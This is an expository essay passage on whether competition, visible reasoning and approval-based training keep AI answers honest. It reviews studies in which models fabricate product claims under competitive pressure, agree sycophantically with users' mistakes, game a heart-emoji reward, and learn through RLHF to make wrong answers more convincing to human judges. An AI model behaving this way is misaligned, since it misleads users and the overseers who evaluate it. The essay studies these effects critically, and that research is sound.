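The discussion so far has assumed that buyers notice when a seller withholds information. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) study markets where some buyers don't. A shrouded attribute is a feature that the seller hides, such as the price of printer ink or a hotel's extra charges. Gabaix and Laibson show why an honest competitor can fail to win customers by exposing what a rival hides.

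Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide. Half of the guests don't think about the minibar when they book, and each of them ends up paying $40 for it, nearly all profit. Competition for these guests pushes the room price down to $80. A savvy guest takes the $80 room and spends $5 on snacks at a shop. A rival then opens with a fairly priced minibar and a $100 room, and advertises to explain what the other hotels are doing. A guest who understands the advertisement learns that she can pay $85 in total by staying at an $80 hotel and bringing her own snacks, so the rival has paid to inform a customer who has no reason to choose it.

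If a company warns people about its rivals' uncheckable answers, some of those people might likewise keep the cheaper product and start checking important answers with a calculator or a second model. The parallel is imperfect because the hotel profits from the minibar, while an AI company earns nothing directly from a mistake. It is closest when a company overcharges for hidden reasoning or does less work than a question needs to save money.

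In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer is perfectly suspicious but can take in only a few of the salesman's pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always presents the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, since she assumes that everything else is no better than the weakest item she saw, but she learns much less than she would from the full set. A company that condenses thousands of words of reasoning into a paragraph similarly chooses which steps to include.

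### Can rivalry between advisers keep them honest?

Customers may not need to see any reasoning if they can make advisers compete. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a person who asks two chatbots the same question. One has the correct answer, and the other can only produce a plausible one. Each tries to be picked, and she wants to pick the one with the correct answer. Her own rough estimate lets her rule out some answers as impossible.

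In the equilibrium that is best for the user, the informed chatbot tells the truth. The main threat to this is hedging, because a moderate answer is less likely to contradict what the user knows. She removes the incentive to hedge by favouring the more extreme answer when both seem possible. If she chose between them at random, the chatbot would benefit from hedging.

The comparison helps most when the user already knows something about the question. In the simplest version, the true answer is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale. If her own estimate is never off by more than a tenth of the scale, she picks the informed chatbot about 91 percent of the time. If it can be off by half the scale, she picks it 67 percent of the time, not far above a coin toss. The comparison also depends on a tie-breaking habit that real users may not have.

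*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about models whose aims differ from the user's. In one example, a doctor consults several AI models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each model's goals include both the patient's health and sales of its sponsor's drug.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three companies each have a model that aims to maximize the patient's benefit plus 3 points if the doctor prescribes that company's drug. The average of the three aims is the patient's benefit plus 1 point, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Because that point is the same for every drug, it doesn't affect which one is best, so the average aim matches the doctor's even though no individual model's aim does.

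The general condition is that some weighted average of the models' aims comes close to the user's. If the models' utilities are U₁ to Uₙ and the user's is u, there must be non-negative weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action she might take and every state of the world. Here ε measures how far off the best average is. The theorem then guarantees that in any equilibrium she does at least as well as with a single perfectly aligned model, minus 2ε.

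In the proof, any model could switch to the advice a perfectly aligned model would give, but in equilibrium none would do better by its own objective if it did. A weighted average of the models' objectives nearly matches the user's, so the switch wouldn't help her much either. Her current advice must therefore be nearly as good as a perfectly aligned model's.

The condition fails when the companies share a bias. Suppose the doctor could also prescribe nothing. All three companies prefer some drug to no drug, so the average now favours prescribing by 1 point, and the guarantee weakens by the same amount. Adding competitors with the same bias wouldn't fix this. Similarly, if every AI company benefits from answers that sound confident, competition between them won't cancel that shared bias.

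Collina and colleagues tested whether a suitable average tends to exist. They gave a model 100 differently worded prompts for judging 1,000 ethical scenarios and compared its scores with those from an original prompt, which stood in for the user. The best weighted combination had about 52 percent less error than the best single version. For movie ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75 percent with weights that didn't have to sum to 1, but a plain average did worse than the best single version. These results support the condition for models that aim at the user's values and err in different directions, but they are weak evidence about companies with similar commercial incentives.

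The theorem also relies on strong assumptions about users. In the basic version, the user knows how each model behaves before she consults it, draws correct inferences from its output and acts on them. In another version, she tries out all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best, as an employer might before signing a contract. This seems more realistic, but she still has to know how much each model would benefit her, which the buyer of a credence good doesn't know. A third version tolerates some mistakes in her final choice but adds assumptions about the information available to her and the models. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised and that such equilibria can be hard to compute.

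This theory also assumes that the models have an incentive to influence what the user does, and that they benefit from her action whether or not she picks them. A company that sells subscriptions mainly wants to be picked.

### What happens when models compete for approval?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write text that an audience would prefer. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and twenty people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read both and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

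The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that a stronger model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
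| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no material. The gain in appeal also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent).

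El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 189 percent rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, but the absolute changes are mostly small. For Llama's sales pitches, the increase was about three more misleading pitches per thousand, while the three measurements of the untrained model ranged from 18 to 25 per thousand. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by traits such as age and income instead of with biographies, sales misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not. The experiment shows that training for approval can increase deception, but it is weaker evidence that such training usually increases it by much.

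The simulation's results differ from the theorem's mostly because the audiences differ. Collina and colleagues assume a user who understands how each model behaves and allows for it. The simulated customers saw two pitches and could not look up the product, so sellers lost nothing by making false claims. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications they can recognise. Someone asking an AI about an unfamiliar subject is probably more like the simulated customers, while a firm that tests several models on its own past cases is more like the user in the theorem.

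Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found much more fabrication without any training. They built a simulated marketplace from real brands' catalogues and had AI merchants write the listings. Each merchant saw only some of its product's true features, along with its rivals' listings. Although the merchants were told to be honest, 63 to 80 percent of the features they added under competitive pressure were false, depending on the model. This figure isn't comparable with El and Zou's, because it counts only added features and the merchants had obvious gaps in their product information to fill. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant sold something distinctive and rose sharply when many merchants sold near-identical goods.

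The false claims worked on AI buyers. When four models chose between an honest listing and one with a single invented feature added, all four picked the false listing at least 80 percent of the time, and two picked it at least 95 percent of the time.

Yang and colleagues then designed a penalty for a marketplace that can't check merchants' claims and has to rely on customers' complaints. Complaints lower a merchant's star rating, and so its sales, only when they exceed roughly the rate an honest merchant would get by mistake. The penalty is harsher on highly rated merchants, whose claims buyers question less. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty but lost 4 to 11 percent under the others tested.

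The penalty protected customers partly by steering them away from badly rated merchants, but on its own it hardly changed what merchants wrote. That changed when a fall in the rating also triggered a short note telling the merchant to reconsider whatever might have hurt its reputation and sales. With the note kept in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. The note did not mention honesty, and a generic note sent at the same times had almost no effect. Explaining in every round how lying led to lost sales worked less well, and about half of the added features were still false.

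This depends on misled customers finding out and complaining. A homeowner who follows a bad sales pitch and never learns that it misled her won't complain. In their simulation, Yang and colleagues set the probability that misled customers complain. A merchant that fabricates just little enough to escape the penalty does limited harm as long as misled customers complain much more often than satisfied ones, but the penalty stops working as the two rates converge.

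## Does visible reasoning help people check an answer?

A customer can complain about a wrong answer or switch providers only if she notices the error. Visible reasoning could help her notice it before she acts on the answer. If it doesn't, she has little reason to pay for it, even if she enjoys reading it. Several recent experiments tested whether visible reasoning helps people notice errors by giving them right and wrong answers with different kinds of reasoning attached.

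### Short solutions with a planted error

The planted-error experiment by Lim and colleagues is the most direct test of how the layout of reasoning affects checking. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the solutions in six formats, and 50 participants recruited in university classes each looked for errors in all six versions of one problem. Each planted error was either a miscalculation or a false premise.

| Format | Overall preference | Located the planted error | False alarms on sound versions | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) |
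|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Most common of five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Filled-in template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

Participants rated plain steps easiest to understand and were most willing to rely on them. But they seem to have overrated the structured formats. Asked about confidence in a decision, 16 people chose the plan, 15 the subproblems and only 4 plain steps. Sixteen also picked the subproblems as best for critical evaluation, although that format produced the most false alarms.

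Participants located a planted mistake nearly as well with subproblems as with plain steps, so breaking a problem up doesn't necessarily hide errors, but it may make readers suspicious of sound work. Structure also did little to show readers which step mattered most. Participants' agreement on this, measured from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.30 for plain steps, 0.26 for the plan, 0.19 for the subproblems and 0.11 for the template.

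These were easy conditions for checking. The solutions averaged about four steps and covered school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions that came with the relevant text. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats. Participants also saw six solutions to the same problem, so they could spot a mistake by comparing them, which a customer with one answer can't do. Each person judged each format once, so the two error rates for a format together rest on at most 50 judgments. All the text came from one model, and a different prompt might have produced a better plan. The 95.5 percent for plain steps is probably close to the best an untrained reader can do with visible reasoning, and many readers could have solved these problems themselves.

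### Harder questions and longer reasoning

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) used harder material in *Explaining Too Much?*. The team, mostly academics with one author at Microsoft Research, had 559 people in the United States answer ten logic questions in the style of the American law school admission test, with an AI assistant available. The assistant was right on five of the ten, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored 5.

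One group saw only the assistant's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
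| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Average length of session (minutes) | 43 | 59 | 51 |

GPT-5 produced both the summaries and the bare answers, so a difference between models can't explain the results. Participants enjoyed and trusted the assistant more when it showed summaries, but they performed no better. Sessions with summaries also took 16 minutes longer, partly because they included extra survey questions about the reasoning.

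The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5's traces are hidden, so the researchers used GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, for that group. They chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but the smaller model's writing style may still have lowered people's scores. The button could also have affected the result, although the researchers point out that it gave people time to think for themselves, which should have helped.

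Seeing the AI's reasoning didn't help participants recognise their own mistakes either. On a 100-point scale, people who saw only answers were 6.5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The gap was 6.2 points for those who saw summaries of the reasoning and 4.7 for those who saw full traces, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

Participants' accounts suggest a reason. Only 21 percent of those with full traces, and 29 percent of those with summaries, said they worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's. About a third of the full-trace group mostly took the model's answer. Another tenth complained that the traces were too long or confusing, and some of them asked the assistant for a shorter version.

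Many customers ask questions they couldn't answer themselves. Palod and colleagues studied that situation in a paid experiment, giving high school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers the participants saw were wrong, and what accompanied the answers varied by group.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
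|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, but their results show a real benefit. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This would help less in ordinary use. If a model is wrong 5 percent of the time, a customer who accepts every answer is already right 95 percent of the time. She mainly needs help spotting the wrong answers, and participants with the full trace were no better at rejecting those than participants with no explanation.

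Seeing arguments for and against an answer helped people reject wrong answers, and they still accepted more right ones than the group with no explanation. The improvement was about seven judgments in a hundred, and each group had only 25 people, so this promising result needs a larger test.

A larger experiment found no gain in accuracy from explanations. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three groups also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy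 stayed about the same, even though they learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

These explanations contained little that a reader could check. A student's study time and health make a pass more or less likely, but a reader can't use them to establish that the student passed. An explanation of a forecast may read as smoothly as a proof, but it gives the reader much less protection against accepting a wrong answer.

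### How errors get past readers

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues studied which flaws readers notice in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the model's verdict, and whether they would trust it to make similar judgments.

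People flagged 69 percent of the contradictions and 66 percent of the invented details, but only 39 percent of the missing steps. They also flagged 16 percent of the sound reasoning. The survey asked everyone whether there was an error, so readers who aren't asked would probably catch fewer.

Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that trust mostly reflects whether people like the verdict. But trust was also lower when the reasoning was bad. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 3.23 for sound reasoning, 2.86 when a step was missing, 2.33 for contradictions and 2.22 for invented details. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who noticed an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who didn't gave an average of 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning.

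So readers seem to care about errors once they see them. A correlation can't show whether agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully or finding an error makes them disagree, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it does. Moral questions also leave more room for disagreement than a mortgage calculation does.

The researchers also varied the reasoning's confidence by swapping words such as "might" for ones such as "definitely". People reported an error 50 percent of the time with hedged wording and 41 percent with confident wording, while their trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Still, a company could make its model's mistakes harder to notice by changing a few words, and a survey of users' trust would not detect this.

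Missing steps are also common in practice. Park and colleagues collected explanations of similar scenarios from six models and had GPT-5.2 classify their flaws. Between 56 and 68 percent of the explanations left out something necessary, depending on the model. This is a particular problem for reasoning summaries, which leave things out by design, so the reader can't tell whether the model also skipped a missing step.

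Asking another AI to check the reasoning helps if the user knows what to ask for. When the researchers simply asked a model whether there was an error, it caught 31 percent of the missing steps. When they described the possible kinds of error, it caught 79 percent. With both prompts, the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the sound reasoning. A prompt that focused on missing steps raised detection to 90 percent, but the model then flagged half of the sound reasoning.

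Finding a real flaw in a model's reasoning doesn't prove that its answer is wrong, which limits the value of checking. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on school mathematics with reasoning traces that a program could verify. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid traces, so a reader who rejected every answer with an invalid trace would have rejected those correct answers too.

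### Making checks cheaper

Explanations can help under some conditions. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld (2024) for the point that an explanation helps only when it lets people verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the point that people verify only when doing so takes little enough effort. Fernandes and colleagues read the Vasconcelos paper almost the opposite way, as predicting that explanations that take effort to read will reduce blind reliance. They present their full-trace result as evidence against that prediction.

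Lim and colleagues' interpretation better fits the trade-off between the time checking takes and the errors it catches. A longer explanation takes more of the homeowner's time, so it makes her less likely to check unless it also helps her catch more errors. If this interpretation is right, we should expect poor results with full traces. The same reasoning could explain much of the difference between experiments, because readers could recompute a step of school arithmetic in seconds but had nothing to recompute in a forecast about a student.

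Long traces are hard to check, even for experienced users. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they looked at traces sometimes or often. The researchers showed them a trace containing errors and asked how they would find the errors. Some would start with the model's plan, others with its key assumptions or with places where it repeated itself. They complained about the length and said they lost track of the reasoning when the model went back and revised it. To check a fact, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

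Chen and colleagues then built a tool called ReasonDiag that does part of the checking. It splits a trace into sentences and identifies which earlier statements each one depends on. It looks up factual claims online, translates logical steps into formulas that a program can check, and draws a diagram of how a mistake affects later steps. In a 97-step arithmetic trace, a mathematics student used the diagram to follow a wrong final answer back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another participant examined a trace about a baseball player's statistics, in which the model first gave a figure with phrases such as "I'm not sure" and later repeated it as fact without new evidence.

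ReasonDiag found 80 percent of the errors that human annotators had marked in 13 traces, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged contained one, so users would have to dismiss more than two false alarms for every real error. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were right. Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The researchers didn't give a comparable group the plain text, so the rating doesn't show how much the tool improved checking. A session covering two traces took about 50 minutes, including the introduction. That may be worthwhile for the developer of a medical system, but few people would spend that long checking an answer about a mortgage.

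*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared diagrams with plain text. The system uses a language model to divide a reasoning trace into phases and summarise each one, then displays the phases as nested boxes or along a timeline. Readers can open any phase to see the original words. Eighteen people from varied backgrounds understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either diagram than with the raw text, and said it took less effort. This is good evidence that presentation can make a trace easier to follow. But the study measured how well people understood the model's strategy, and a reader who understands the strategy can still miss a wrong digit. The summaries also come from a model, which can leave out the step that went wrong.

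Cheaper tools will create demand only among people who already want to inspect reasoning. Comments from ReasonDiag's testers suggested they would need it occasionally rather than every day, and Google has said that few users of its app read reasoning traces.

Sources may make an answer easier to check. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This is probably because a source gives the reader evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own argument. The homeowner could compare the fee in an answer with the lender's published terms without following the reasoning. But she would have to open the page, and a citation that nobody opens could make an answer more persuasive in the same way as a long explanation.

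### Reasoning people like and reasoning they can use

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes 83 percent of the time for the one-sided arguments, 72 percent for the arguments for and against, 64 percent for the summaries and 57 percent for the actual traces. A different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, and they led people to accept the most wrong answers.

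In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated raw traces from the model DeepSeek-R1 the least comprehensible and the most effortful and frustrating. They found summaries and explanations written after the fact easier to understand.

But a trace can be useful because it is hard to follow. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted 87 percent of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36 percent when they called it unhelpful. Their judgments were right 56 percent of the time in the first case and 67 percent in the second. A confusing trace apparently served as a rough warning that the model was struggling. A company that tidies up such a trace, or replaces it with a fluent summary, may please its customers but remove that warning.

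Enjoyment may also make people overconfident. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, participants who found the assistant more interesting and enjoyable tended to overestimate their scores more, even after the researchers accounted for trust. Those who said they had carefully monitored their own thinking also overestimated slightly more. These are correlations, but they suggest that customers' own reports are a poor guide to whether they check an AI's work.

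Some explanations, such as plain steps, were both useful and popular. Arguments for and against an answer were the second most popular kind of explanation in Palod and colleagues' study, and the people who found them helpful judged 64 percent of answers correctly, more than those who found any other kind helpful. But a company that chose the explanation rated most helpful would have picked the one-sided argument.

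## What does training on user approval reward?

Users' approval influences a model's explanation style through training, though companies seldom choose that style by counting votes. If raters miss an error, training on their ratings does not discourage it and may reward the writing that hid it.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The company trains a reward model on these choices, then adjusts the language model so that it more often writes replies the reward model scores highly.

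Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If reply A scores r_A and reply B scores r_B, the formula assumes that people choose A with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 percent chance. Training uses the formula to work backward from people's choices to scores, so a reply that wins 53 percent of its comparisons ends up 0.12 points ahead. The formula doesn't include correctness, which raises a reply's score only if it changes which reply people choose.

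Suppose raters compare the homeowner's two answers, the plain arithmetic and the fluent sales pitch. Those who check the figures choose the correct answer 95 percent of the time. The rest go by how the answers read and choose it 35 percent of the time. If a share c of raters check, raters choose the correct answer in 0.35 + 0.6c of the comparisons, which is half when c is 25 percent.

| Raters who check | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Its lead in reward | How often the trained model gives it |
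|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | −0.36 | 3% |
| 20% | 47% | −0.12 | 23% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 53% | +0.12 | 77% |
| 50% | 65% | +0.62 | almost always |

The last column shows how training magnifies a small lead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process mathematically. Training pushes the model towards high rewards while keeping it close to its starting point. In the ideal case, it multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard training pushes, then rescales the results to add up to one. The table assumes that both answers start equally likely and that β is 10. When a fifth of raters check, the raters are almost evenly split, but the trained model gives the sales pitch about three times out of four.

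Real training only approximates this ideal, and the effect is much smaller if the model rarely gives the sales pitch to begin with. A model that starts out giving it 1 percent of the time would end up giving it about 3 percent of the time under the same training.

Heavy defeats also affect the reward more than narrow wins. Suppose wrong answers win 55 percent of the votes in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1 percent in the tenth, where the error is glaring. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answers then earn a lower reward on average, even though they usually win. Raters who catch only blatant errors can therefore still steer a model towards correct answers. When training optimizes strongly for reward, though, the highest-scoring replies matter more than the average, and a few very convincing wrong answers can reverse the result.

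Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the replies that agreed earned a higher average reward. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the prompts where agreement had earned more, and less common on the rest.

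### What raters choose

Going along with a user's mistake is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did the early work linking it to human ratings in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model used these labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices and was correct on 71.3 percent of a held-out set.

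Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred, but truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters evidently liked both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues next used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

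This is some evidence that training on approval rewards reasoning, since corrections beat endorsements more often when they included an explanation. It doesn't establish that raters or the reward model used the explanation to check anything. The explained corrections were longer than the bare ones, and the comparison unfairly favored the endorsements because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

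In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) dispute the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They had an AI grader judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each reply endorsed them. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The first dataset is the one Sharma and colleagues used.

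| Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Real users of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak, and ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But the Arena voters were the only real users, and they favoured agreement most strongly when someone's claim about a moral or personal matter was wrong. Their preference for agreeable replies also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, while the crowdworkers' preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The Arena's paired replies usually come from different models, so the agreeable replies may also have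 been better in other ways. Still, this result gives a company less reason to trust its customers' votes than its paid annotators' votes.

Approval training isn't the only source of sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training.

### Rewards that raters never intended

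A reward model can also give higher scores to features that its raters dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this by having a language model rewrite ordinary answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each of the five features, three people judged 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

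Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. People's choices had a slight negative correlation with the exaggerated features (−0.12), while the models' choices had a positive one (+0.36).

The bias probably came from small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two replies contained jargon, the human raters in that data chose it 54.4 percent of the time, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to use more technical terms. A reward model can learn to treat the jargon itself as a sign of quality. Raters may also penalise vague statements less often than specific ones, because vague statements are harder to prove wrong.

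Jargon and vagueness both make an answer harder to check. Training on such a reward model could therefore make a company's answers less legible than its customers want, even if the customers' own choices slightly favour clarity. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training examples in which the exaggerated version was rejected. The reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and it maintained its performance on a general test of reward models.

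### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

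The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers to the reading questions and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more money for correct judgments. The students could run the code and write their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
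|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The trained programming model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one example, one of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. A program from the untrained model was also wrong, passing 58.3 percent of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

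*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems with this experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that, by the paper's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given any of the story. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so training could reward little except persuasion.

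Chandna and colleagues reran one of the reading experiments with full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model and instructions but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story mattered a great deal. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had lost part of their text, and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so it is unclear whether wrong answers from a properly trained model would also fool more people.

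The repaired experiment suggests that approval training can teach correctness when the judge has the information needed to check the answer. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. If a reward model in a company's training pipeline can't see the relevant document, engineers can fix that. A customer who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may be just as unable to check the answer, but her thumbs-up still goes into the data.

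### Rewards from a live product

Paid annotators follow instructions and usually have time to read, whereas users click on whatever they like. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, but it helps explain why a company would want more hearts.

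The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and released the resulting models to randomly chosen users. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent and the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. With a larger weight, the rate rose by 28 percent, from about 10 to 13 hearts per 10,000 messages, and the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent.

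The replies became more cheerful, but their length barely changed. Users often give a heart when saying goodbye, so the model also learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in every reply. Han and colleagues report that the reward model seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. They recommend using the reward model only alongside separate checks for accuracy and safety.

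Anthropic's users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The paper examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for cases in which the model might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, most often because Claude validated what the user already thought. People who volunteer a rating may not be typical, but their ratings are the ones a company would have for training.

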